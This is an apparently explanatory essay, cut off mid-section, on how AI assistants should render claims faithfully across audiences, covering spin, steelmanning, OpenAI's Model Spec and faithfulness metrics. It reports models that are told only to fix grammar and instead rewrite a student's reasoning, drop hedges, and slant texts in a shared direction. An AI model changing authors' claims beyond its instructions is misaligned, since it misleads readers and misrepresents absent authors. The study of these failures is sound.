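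Spin affects experts slightly. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) reports an experiment in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract of a cancer trial, either the original with spin or a version researchers had rewritten without it. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

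Patients seem easier to mislead. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), 900 people, mostly patients, read news stories about drugs. Spin raised their ratings of the likely benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points on the same kind of scale. Part of that difference may come from warnings the researchers added to the versions without spin, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients.

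Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. Of the 17 trials with spin in the abstract, 16 had the same spin in the press release and the news story. Of the 24 without spin in the abstract, only three had it in the press release. An assistant that summarises an abstract for a newsletter is therefore quite likely to start from text that already contains spin.

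Spin swayed language models more than it swayed the clinicians. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models, all now old, the 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 experiment. On average, the models rated a treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract had spin, nearly five times the clinicians' 0.71. The spin also carried over into summaries the models wrote for a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models rated these summaries and scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. No people rated the summaries, so it's unclear how much they would have misled a human reader. Yun and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models had made the spin worse or only passed it on.

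One pair of abstracts shows how hard it is to write a neutral version. In a breast cancer trial, tumours progressed under treatment A at 0.92 times the rate under treatment B, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B. That is too strong, because the interval includes tumours progressing up to 14% faster under A. The rewritten abstract concluded that A "was not more effective", which is also too strong if taken literally, because A may have slowed progression by up to 26%. Cancer specialists probably read the phrase as "the trial failed to show a difference", but a model or a patient might not. So some of the 3.38-point gap may reflect neutral versions that sounded too negative. That can't explain why the models reacted so much more strongly than clinicians to the same abstracts.

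When asked to look for spin, the models could often recognise it. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment cut the gap in ratings from 3.38 to 1.14 points. This worked less well on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

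An assistant restating the breast cancer abstract should keep the authors' conclusion, since they did draw it, and put the main result next to it:

> The authors conclude that treatment A was at least as effective as treatment B. Their main comparison doesn't settle this, because the data are consistent with anything from 26% slower to 14% faster tumour progression with A.

### Slant that nobody asked for

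The newsletter editor wanted the study to look weak, but models also slant texts for people who want no such thing. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 of them to have GPT-4o mini available. About half of those 55 used it for advice or not at all, and their essays resembled the ones that people wrote without it. The rest had it generate much of the text, and the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among them than in the group without a model. (That is a relative increase. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, it would mean about 51%.)

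The participants chose how heavily to use the model, so this comparison isn't randomised. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results as everyone else.

The second part of the research avoids this problem because the writers had already committed to a position. In 2021, a group of 86 students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The models replaced far more of the wording than the students had, and their revisions moved the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' revisions moved them in many different directions.

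One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it deleted "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows. Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini's revision kept the student's conclusion but reduced the objections to saying that the technology is imperfect. Each sentence of that revision might pass a check, but a reader wouldn't learn that the student had taken the other side seriously.

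These examples show that such changes happen even with a narrow instruction, but the researchers picked them and didn't report how many of the 86 conclusions changed. Their main measure doesn't supply that number. It places each essay on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a change of style can also move an essay. The slant also varied with the topic. Heavy use was associated with neutrality about money, while the edits tended to favour self-driving cars, so a user can't correct for the slant by assuming it is always the same.

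Models may also change which considerations get attention. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 submissions to a machine learning conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to a model. The models' reviews commented less on clarity and relevance and more on reproducibility and scalability. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 in the paper's results, compared with 4.13 for the reviews by people. The abstract overstates this difference as a full point.

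Whole viewpoints can disappear when a text passes through several models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 steps, instructing it at each step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text described three views of how organisations should handle personal data. On average, 0.91 of the three views survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The original attributed each view to people who held it, but later versions often presented a framework for thinking about the issue instead, so readers could no longer tell that anyone disagreed. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed a few that survived in different wording.

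Another text gave four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes. Two were of a kind earlier research had found persuasive, such as housing costs, and two were weaker, such as environmental benefits. The environmental argument kept 34% of its key ideas when it appeared alone but only 14% when it appeared with the other three. Across this issue and another about a campus speaker, arguments for and against survived at about the same rate (19% and 20%). The model favoured strong arguments over weak ones and showed little sign of favouring a political side.

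A chain of 100 steps is unusual, and "share the important parts" encourages a model to leave things out. An instruction to keep every viewpoint might work much better. But one of the largest changes happened in a single step. Posts by an anxious person were still recognisably anxious 96% of the time after 100 steps. When the model then rewrote them for a human reader, that fell to 27%, and most of the rest sounded hopeful. A nurse's frightened letter about the drive home could sound optimistic by the time it reached the hospital board.

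### Charity, Rapoport's rules, the Ideological Turing Test and steelmanning

A rewrite that drops weak arguments can make a case look better than it was. Suppose a resident opposes the apartments mainly because nobody consulted the neighbours. If a rewrite drops that and keeps a stronger point about traffic, it makes her seem more persuasive than she is and gives her a concern she may not have. Four well-known practices for treating other people's views fairly come up in discussions of this problem, and they differ in how much they allow a view to change.

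To understand anyone, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. Donald Davidson argued that we can do this only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards. This principle of charity explains why "orange" was a better word than "hippopotamus" for something a man squeezes at breakfast. It helps an interpreter choose between possible meanings, but it doesn't justify repairing an argument whose meaning is already clear.

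Charity is riskier between communities, because interpreting a speaker as right "by our own lights" means using the interpreter's standards. A secular reader may charitably take a preacher's claim that Jesus walked on water to mean that faith overcomes fear, when the preacher may well mean it literally.

Rapoport's rules are advice for critics, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew from the work of Anatol Rapoport, who studied conflict and cooperation. Before criticising people, you first restate their position so well that they thank you and wish they had put it that way themselves. You then list what you agree on and what you have learned from them. The first rule allows some improvement, since the author may prefer your wording to her own, but she can object if you go too far.

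In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test on the economics website Econlib. Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan offered to test this by joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. A voter who guessed at random would pick the impostor one time in six.

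The judges have to hold the view themselves. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than conservatives. Another reader complained that Caplan had cut the opening words of Krugman's remark, "In my experience with these things". Whether or not Caplan intended it, the omission spun the remark by making the claim sound more sweeping than it was.

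Steelmanning means restating a view in a stronger form than its holders gave it. The name is a play on "straw man", a weak, easily refuted version of an opponent's argument.

The four practices can produce very different texts. Suppose a nurse writes to the newsletter, "I've napped before driving home for thirty years and never crashed, so the hospital owes us a nap room."

| Practice | What it might produce |
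|---|---|
| Charity | A reading of "never crashed" as "never crashed on the way home from a night shift" |
| Rapoport's first rule | "You've tested this on your own drive for thirty years, and you want the hospital to learn from it." The nurse confirms this before hearing any criticism. |
| Ideological Turing Test | "Thirty years of nights taught me what keeps me awake. I don't need a study." Nurses who agree with her take the writer for one of them. |
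| Steelmanning | "Short naps reduce sleepiness, and a nap room costs less than a lawsuit." |

The steelman replaces the nurse's grounds, so it is a new argument for the same audience. The Ideological Turing Test can also mislead a translator, though less obviously. A convincing impersonation shows that the writer understands a group, but it can attribute to the nurse a claim she never made, such as that she doesn't need a study.

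### When to improve an argument

Rob Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* that steelmanning is a useful skill for special occasions and shouldn't be a standard part of arguing. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* takes the opposite view. Comments on the two posts suggest that the posts are partly about different goals. One commenter on Bensinger's post reads philosophy papers mainly to learn whether their conclusions are true. If a paper's argument fails but a similar one works, that reader wants to hear the one that works, even if the author didn't intend it.

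The same commenter describes arguing with a religious person about free will for over an hour. The commenter was defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine what they do. At the end, the other person said the commenter must be right in some sense, because humans have free will and God knows the future perfectly. The commenter thought this was an excellent religious translation of the point and wished it had come sooner.

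It's a good case for restating an opponent's view in your own terms, but it gives little support for doing so in the opponent's absence, because the commenter was there to say which parts of the restatement were right and disagreed with some of the details. A secular compatibilist also wouldn't give God's knowledge of the future as a reason. An assistant that sent the religious version to a congregation as the commenter's own argument would be attributing a belief in God to an apparently secular author.

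A stronger version of a view misrepresents the people who hold it when it appears under their name and they would reject it or had never thought of it. Readers may then wrongly predict what those people will do. A hospital board that had seen only the steelman of the nurse's letter might expect her to lose interest in the room if the hospital's insurance covered lawsuits. Improvement can also hide something readers need to know. If someone writes a pamphlet against hiring foreign nurses out of contempt for them, a version that covers only language tests makes the writer sound like someone those nurses could safely work for.

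Users still have good reasons to ask for a steelman. The injured nurse's lawyer needs to prepare for the hospital's best argument, including one that its lawyers haven't thought of yet. The board may simply want to know whether a nap room is a good idea, and the best case for it matters more than who made it. The assistant can help both of them by giving the original argument first and marking the change in the text itself, where it will survive copying:

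> The nurse argues from her thirty years of experience. She doesn't make the stronger case that short naps reduce sleepiness and a room would cost less than a lawsuit.

A commenter on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* asks how anyone could steelman ideas without understanding them first. Giving the original first also helps check that understanding, because if the assistant has misunderstood the nurse, the mistake is easier to spot in a plain account of her letter than in an argument she never made.

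### Changing the tone

Many people who want an argument improved only want it to sound less hostile. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested more polite or more understanding ways for one person to phrase a message before sending it, and that person could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The partners of people who received suggestions reported better conversations and more respect for the other side's right to its views, but opinions on gun control did not measurably change.

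This is early evidence that a model can change the tone of a disagreement without changing anybody's position. However, the writers saw every suggestion before it was sent and could reject any that distorted their meaning. An author has no such chance when someone pastes their article into an assistant. The result is also about people's opinions after the chat, and a single message could lose a claim without changing anyone's opinion.

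Later work has gone beyond tone. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a model write statements for groups of people in Britain who disagreed, then revise them after criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That may be good for a group that wants to agree, but a statement everyone can endorse is not a faithful account of what each person thinks.

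Tone and content are also hard to separate. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked the models for general or minimal revisions of the car essays, the revisions used noticeably more emotional language, both positive and negative. An assistant that softens an angry letter should check that the accusation is still there, because softening can turn "The hospital ignored three warnings" into "there may be room to improve communication."

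### Two checks

One check for spin is to ask whether the assistant would treat the opposing view the same way. Suppose another study found that shorter shifts went with a fifth fewer near-misses, with the same interval from 3% to 34%. The newsletter editor wants shorter shifts, so she probably wouldn't write "as small as 3%" about that study, which means her wording about the first study fails the check. Scores for political even-handedness apply this idea to many pairs of prompts.

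The check is harder to apply when the evidence is unequal. Suppose one view rests on evidence from 412 people, while a hospital consultant who writes that naps leave nurses groggy cites one nurse who said so. Treating the two views alike means applying the same rules to both, not giving them equal space or making them sound equally certain. For example, the assistant should state how many people each claim rests on and not add "only" to either number, since readers can compare the numbers themselves.

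This check detects favouritism, but it misses a rendering that damages every view equally. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, arguments for and against a policy survived at almost the same rate, so the chains would easily pass, even though both sides had lost about four-fifths of their key ideas.

The other check is to ask whether readers would feel misled if they later saw the source. A nurse who read the editor's item and then found the study's figure of a fifth would feel misled, and so would a board member who read an unlabelled steelman and then found the nurse's letter. This check catches damage that the first one misses, because it compares the rendering with the original rather than with the treatment of a rival view.

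Comparing a summary with its source won't catch spin that is already in the source. Suppose a patient reads in a summary that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B, then finds the same words in the paper's abstract. She won't feel misled by the summary, although both texts have misled her about the trial. The assistant has to compare the paper's conclusion with the paper's numbers, as well as comparing its own summary with that conclusion.

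Readers can also feel misled by a faithful rendering. A nurse who reads "a bigger difference than chance alone would usually produce" in the newsletter, and later finds "significant" in the study, may suspect the editor of playing the result down. Someone who knows the statistical meaning of "significant" could quickly explain that the two phrasings agree. A better test of a rendering is therefore whether readers would still feel misled after a member of the source community had explained the original to them.

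## What the assistant owes the author, the user and the reader

Every translation involves an author, a user and a reader. The author made the original claim and is usually absent. The user asked for the translation and can ask for another if the first one disappoints. The reader will act on the result, often without knowing that an assistant helped write it. The newsletter item that made the nap study look weak would please the union editor, but the researchers would object to it, and a nurse who drove home without napping because of it would have the strongest complaint.

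Any two of the author, the user and the reader can want different things. A lawyer may want the researchers to sound surer than they were. A researcher who wrote that a drug was "at least as effective" as its rival would like the phrase repeated, while a patient would be better off with the numbers next to it. The editor hopes her readers will miss the figure of a fifth, but they would rather see it. The conflict shrinks when one person has two of the roles. A researcher who asks for a plainer version of her own abstract may drop a hedge if she has become more confident, because she made the claim.

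### Asserting and attributing

People who assert a claim take responsibility for it, so others may ask for their reasons and expect them to defend the claim or withdraw it. People who attribute a claim to someone else are responsible mainly for reporting it correctly. For example, if naps don't prevent crashes, "Naps prevent crashes" is false, but "The consultant wrote that naps prevent crashes" is still true if the consultant wrote it.

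The sociologist Erving Goffman pointed out that the word "speaker" covers three jobs: uttering the words, choosing them, and holding the position they express. A press secretary may utter words that a speechwriter chose to express a minister's position. In a rendering, the assistant chooses the words, but the position should still be the author's. If the rendering leaves out the attribution, readers will assume that the position belongs to whoever presents it to them. In a chat window, an unattributed "Nurses who nap report fewer near-misses" is the assistant's claim. Once the editor prints it under her own name, it becomes hers, and readers will ask her which nurses it refers to, a question the researchers could answer but she may not be able to.

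Some verbs of attribution also imply a judgment about the claim. "Showed" and "discovered" commit the writer to it, since nobody can discover something false, and "claimed" hints at doubt. "Reported" and "wrote" are close to neutral, so they are good defaults. An attribution in one sentence doesn't clearly cover the next. In "The preacher says nurses must have a day of rest. The hospital is breaking God's law," a reader can't tell from the second sentence whether the user agrees with the preacher. The assistant should therefore repeat the attribution wherever the claim is controversial.

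Attribution doesn't remove all responsibility. In English libel law, a person who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it, and attributing the claim is not in itself a defence. An inaccurate report can also wrong the person it quotes. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had quoted him as saying things he hadn't said. The US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation doesn't amount to knowing falsehood unless the alteration materially changes the meaning. A translator needs about that much freedom to change an author's words, but shouldn't put the changed words in quotation marks.

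### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out rules for its assistant and gives each one a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a "root" rule. The user, or the developer whose product runs on the model, can override a "user" rule with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a "guideline".

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises the rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with essentially the same order of authority. But OpenAI reworded many lines, so the current wording may differ from the October 2025 rules in this table.

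| Subject | Rule in the October 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Agenda | The assistant must never steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering can include concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". |
| Objectivity | By default, it should rely on evidence, describe significant views fairly and present the strongest arguments for each. |
| Requested perspectives | It should generally argue for any position on request, such as a three-storey limit on city buildings. |
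| Honesty | By default, it should not mislead the user, the developer or third parties, whether by false statements or by leaving out, on purpose, a fact that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". |
| Uncertainty | It should express doubt whenever this would or should affect what the user does, normally in words instead of percentages. |
| Supplied text | When it transforms a text, for example by translating it, it should leave alone whatever nobody asked it to change. |

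OpenAI illustrates the last rule with a short program for finding the lowest number in a list. The program starts from zero and looks for anything lower, so it wrongly returns zero when every number is positive. A user asks the assistant only to label the program's data types. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels and mention the bug below the code without fixing it. If a developer wants only the code, the assistant should add the labels without fixing or mentioning the bug.

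It's less clear how to apply the rule to an argument. A lawyer who asks for a finding "for a judge" has asked for changes without specifying them, so the rule doesn't settle whether the assistant can drop the interval. The objectivity rule might even work against the author, because an assistant that looked for the strongest argument for a nap room would steelman the nurse's letter instead of translating it. The Model Spec also requires factual claims to be correct, so an assistant that repeats an author's mistake without attributing it breaks that rule.

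The uncertainty rule is about the assistant's own doubts. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one, which makes sense when someone asks for the population of Paraguay. In a translation, however, the author's hedge is part of the right answer. Even if naps do prevent near-misses, a translation in which the researchers say so flatly would misrepresent what they said.

The honesty rule covers third parties, but it defines a misleading omission by what the *user* understands. The union editor already knows that the study found a difference of a fifth, so leaving it out doesn't change her understanding, but it does mislead her readers. The rule is also user-level, so an explicit instruction can override it, and OpenAI relies partly on its separate usage policies to stop people from misleading others with the output.

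The author has the weakest position of the three, because quoted text has no authority over the assistant. A line like "do not share this outside the group" isn't an instruction it has to follow. The assistant should still consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets a request. The 2026 version of the Model Spec may help authors and readers a little. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the values, care, as including attention to the people affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. But a translation between communities involves two sets of norms, and following one can mean breaking the other.

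These rules describe what OpenAI intends, which may not be what a user gets. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow it.

### When the source is wrong

Suppose a nurse writes in a leaflet that a twenty-minute nap makes up for a lost night's sleep, and a user wants the leaflet restated for the hospital board. A nap helps, but it doesn't make up for a whole night. The best argument for correcting the claim in the restated version is that the board may base a policy on it. Busy directors skim, and an error looks more credible in clean official prose than it did in the leaflet.

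But the board may need to know what the nurse wrote, perhaps so that it can reply to her. A corrected version would make her seem better informed than she is, and the board would answer an argument she didn't make. The assistant may also be mistaken. If nine in ten of its corrections are right, one in ten replaces a true claim with a false one, and a reader who knows better can catch the error only if the assistant shows what it changed.

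The argument for leaving the claim in place is stronger, as long as the assistant attributes it. It could write, "The leaflet's author states that a twenty-minute nap makes up for a lost night's sleep," and add separately that sleep research doesn't support this. OpenAI recommends something similar in an example where a user believes the Earth is flat. The assistant replies that some people believe this but scientists agree that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and it doesn't press the point when the user disagrees. OpenAI clarified its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

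An assistant should be careful about calling a claim false when two communities have different standards. If the preacher misquotes a verse, the assistant can point it out, because his own congregation would call that a mistake. But only outsiders reject his belief that God commanded a day of rest, so an assistant that "corrected" it would be taking a side in the argument it was supposed to translate.

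### When the user wants the hedges removed

The nurse's lawyer asks the assistant to take the hedges out of her brief. She can argue that she will sign it, that it is hers, and that she could easily delete the words herself. Some hedges are also clutter, and cutting "may possibly suggest" to "may suggest" loses almost nothing. But the judge hasn't agreed to read a strengthened version of the researchers' claims, and the researchers aren't there to object.

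Granting such requests also affects lawyers who never make them. Suppose briefs cite 100 studies, of which 30 state their findings flatly and 70 hedge them, and lawyers have the hedges removed from half of the 70. Judges would then see 65 flat findings. A judge who knew this would have to discount all 65, including the 30 that were flat in the original.

In this case, the request would also backfire. The only hedge in the sentence about the nurses is "possibly", and it qualifies the explanation about commutes. Without it, the researchers would be telling the court that the nappers had fewer near-misses to report because they lived closer to work, which would help the hospital. The lawyer would prefer to cut the whole clause, but that would hide the main weakness in her evidence.

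The assistant can give a lawyer a firm sentence in her own voice, such as "We contend that a nap would have prevented this crash," but it can't attribute a claim that firm to the researchers. A judge reading her brief expects the truth about what a study found. By contrast, OpenAI lets its assistant invent government statistics for a satirical article, reasoning that it isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

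### When readers will misread a faithful sentence

Suppose the researchers write, "There is no evidence that napping prevents crashes," and mean that nobody has looked. Many nurses will take this to mean that naps don't work. The assistant could leave the sentence alone, since it is accurate and the assistant's guess about the readers may be wrong. A text full of defences against misreading is also tiring and slightly insulting. Changing the sentence to "Naps may well prevent crashes" would go too far, because it would replace the nurses' undue pessimism with optimism that the researchers never expressed.

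But a writer who foresees a misunderstanding and does nothing is partly responsible for it. The assistant should write, "The researchers say that nobody has yet tested whether napping prevents crashes." This change belongs in the translation itself, because without it the newsletter's readers would come away with a claim that the researchers never made. A correction to the leaflet doesn't belong there, since its readers would believe something false because they had understood the nurse correctly.

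If the assistant can't tell whether the researchers meant that nobody had looked or that several teams had looked and found nothing, it should quote their wording and explain both readings to the user.

### When the author's community objects

A hospital manager pastes in a thread from a private forum where nurses describe nodding off at the wheel, and asks for a version that the board will understand. The nurses might fear that outsiders will misunderstand them. "I was basically dead on the motorway" is ordinary exaggeration among colleagues, but the board could read it as a confession. A careful translation can address that fear. The nurses might also object that the conversation was never meant for the board, and a careful translation makes that problem worse because the board will understand exactly who did what.

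Courts have sometimes taken such objections seriously. In 1976, a judge in Australia's Northern Territory blocked sales there of *Nomads of the Australian Desert*, in which the anthropologist Charles Mountford had published religious secrets that Pitjantjatjara men had told him in confidence. Their objection would have applied even if his account was accurate.

The best argument for translating over a community's objections is that its decisions often affect outsiders. A woman leaving a strict church may need its rules on marriage explained to a family court. If communities could veto translation, the most powerful ones would benefit most, and critics would need permission from the people they criticise.

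So an objection shouldn't settle the matter, but it is a reason to ask how the user got the text and whether it identifies anyone. The assistant can translate a published sermon and mention that the church considers outside summaries inadequate. For the forum thread, it can tell the board that some nurses describe falling asleep on the drive home, and leave out anything that would identify them. Omitting those details helps protect the nurses from a manager who wants to discipline them, and removes little that a manager would need to make the drive safer.

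### Whose interests come first

An assistant could follow a simple policy of putting one party first.

| Case | Fidelity to the author first | Reader first | User first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | Keep the claim and attribute it | Replace it with the truth | Do whatever the user prefers |
| The user wants the hedges removed | Keep them | Keep them if readers need them | Remove them |
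| Readers will misread | Reword without changing the meaning | Reword until readers reach the right conclusion | Reword only if the user wants it |
| The community objects | Translate accurately, or not at all | Translate if readers need to know | Translate |

Putting the user first makes responsibility clear, since the user knows the audience and answers for the result. But unlike a word processor, which nobody expects to raise objections, an assistant chooses the words, and what the user wants can harm other people, as the lawyers' hedges show.

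Putting the reader first gives the assistant the most power, even though it sounds kinder, because the assistant would have to decide what readers ought to conclude and then adjust the author's argument until they concluded it. In a passage of the 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The passage is mainly about users, but the concern is stronger for newsletter readers, who can't reply to the assistant as users can.

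Fidelity to the source benefits readers as well as the author. A judge decides how far to trust a claim partly by who made it, so "the researchers concluded" is no use to her if the assistant has changed the conclusion. But fidelity is not enough on its own, because a perfectly faithful rendering can still get someone hurt, for example by repeating the wrong dose of a drug. Fidelity also doesn't help a user who wants an argument of her own.

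Combining duties to the author, the user and the reader works better than putting any one of them first. Whatever appears under the author's name should be faithful to the author's argument, and the user should decide the rest, including whether to use the author's name at all. If the editor wants to argue against naps, the assistant can help her present that argument as her own. If believing the text could injure a reader, the assistant should include a warning even if nobody asked for one.

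### Should corrections go in a separate note?

One proposal is for the assistant to put every correction in a separate note and never in the translation. Readers could then see who said what, and anyone who thought the assistant was wrong could ignore the note. OpenAI's example of the buggy program works this way in a chat.

The obvious objection is that people forward the paragraph without the note. If each person who forwards it keeps the note 70% of the time, only about 34% of the notes (0.7³) are left after three people. The 70% is a guess, but even at 90%, more than a quarter of the notes would be lost. Software may do no better, since the models in Kwon's experiment dropped most of the doubts in brackets. If a developer has asked for the translation alone, there is no note at all.

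Marks within the text can be misread or lost. Editions of the King James Bible use italics for words the translators added to complete the English, and modern readers can easily mistake the italics for emphasis. Many programs also strip out italics when someone copies the text.

A useful check is to delete the assistant's note and reread what is left. If readers would now misunderstand what the author claimed, the translation is unfaithful. If they would understand the claim but might believe something false, the sentence that makes the claim must also say whose it is. If the false belief is dangerous, that sentence must also correct it: "The leaflet states that strong coffee makes it safe to drive after a night awake, which is false." The last three words are the assistant's, and nobody will think they come from the leaflet.

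The proposal is therefore a good default, but "never" is too strict. The assistant may sometimes need to include a correction in the translation, but it should never attribute that correction to the author.

Notes can also be unfair. If the assistant adds a sceptical footnote to every verse in a sermon, it keeps interrupting the author. It should note only errors that could change what a reader does, and correct a text just as readily when it accepts the conclusion.

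### A form of disclosure

A usable disclosure covers what the assistant changed, what was lost and what the assistant added, and puts the source's own wording beside the key claim. For the newsletter, it might look like this:

In a two-year study of 412 night-shift nurses, those who napped before driving home reported about a fifth fewer near-misses on the road than those who didn't. The data fit a difference of anywhere from 3% to 34%. The researchers write that this was "possibly because they had shorter commutes". The original wording of the main claim was "reported fewer near-misses (rate ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.97)". This version gives the ratio and its interval as percentages. It omits the "95%", which tells specialists how the researchers set the limits of the range, and adds "on the road" because nurses also use "near miss" for a medical error that someone catches in time.

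The editor can print the item with the original wording and keep the other three lines for herself. If a reader forwards only the first paragraph, it still names the study, gives the range and quotes the researchers' hedge.

The disclosure is nearly as long as the item, which is too much for a casual question. In that case, it is enough to give the main claim in its original wording. Full disclosure is worth including when someone will cite the translation or base a decision on it.

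A more serious problem is that the assistant fills in the form itself. If it turns "possibly" into a flat statement without detecting the change, it won't list it, and a short "Lost" line may then falsely reassure readers. The original wording is the only part of the form that doesn't depend on the assistant detecting its own changes. It is safest for software to copy that wording directly from the source, because the assistant can change a sentence again when retyping it.

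## How to test whether a translation is faithful

An assistant may drop "possibly" without listing the change, so the check can't rely on the assistant's own list of changes. Checks range from a formula that runs in milliseconds to a survey that takes weeks. The faster ones are good at detecting whether two texts share a topic, but much worse at detecting whether they make the same claim.

### Embedding similarity

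The cheapest check converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the two lists are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For lists u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of u as an arrow. A score of 1 means that the two lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. A developer might reject every translation that scores below 0.8.

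Comparing the two texts with an embedding model would catch a newsletter item about the wrong study, but it would miss most of the changes that matter here. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) uses an embedding model called MPNet to measure how similar other sentences are to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it, and people use "real" and "hoax" in similar contexts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example with different software. Two long sentences about grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", scored 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

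*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some embedding models could separate a changed concept from an unchanged one and others could not. Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet, which cut the score for the "hoax" sentence to 0.39. But their training data treated a sentence and its hedged version as a match, so the retrained model would place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school". That suits a search engine, but it's a drawback for checking translations because it pushes the scores for "may" and "is" closer together.

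### Consistency checks

Other software estimates whether one text follows from another, which is much closer to the situation test. It compares each sentence of a summary with the source and gives a low score to any that the source doesn't support. In principle, this catches a change from "often" to "always". The usual check only tests whether the translation follows from the source, so it can find a translation that is too strong but not one that is too weak. Also testing whether the source follows from the translation would catch weak translations, but it would count every deliberate omission as a failure.

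*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses a method that finds the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scores the sentence against each passage and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over all the sentences. Keeping the highest score can hide a distortion, and so can averaging. Suppose a paper is titled "Napping cuts near-misses" but, according to its discussion, commutes explain the drop. A translation that copies the title will match it perfectly, and the discussion won't lower the score. And if one sentence in twenty scores 0.1 while the rest score 0.9, the average is still 0.86.

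Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways that should have kept the facts the same, such as paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms. The summaries covered science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. A good faithfulness metric would give the same score before and after, but the scores of all six metrics changed somewhat. AlignScore fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries. MiniCheck was the steadiest, though it dropped when an edit expressed the same fact with a "not". Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness for testing translation between communities, where a good version may share hardly any wording with the source. However, only software checked that the edits had kept the facts. Since models often change certainty when they paraphrase, some of the lower scores may have been correct.

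Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, also checked how metrics' scores change when a person corrects an error in a summary. The QuestEval metric's scores didn't meaningfully improve. Prompting GPT-4o mini to rate consistency worked best. Its ratings rose after corrections and changed little after harmless edits.

GPT-4o mini's ratings also depended on its prior knowledge. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contradict the facts, it sometimes rated a true summary that the article didn't support above a false summary that the article did support. It did this in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with accurate articles. The rate is low, but these errors occur with inaccurate sources, which a translator is most tempted to correct. A model judge with this bias might give a higher rating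 to a version of the nurse's leaflet that silently corrects her claim about naps.

### Model judges

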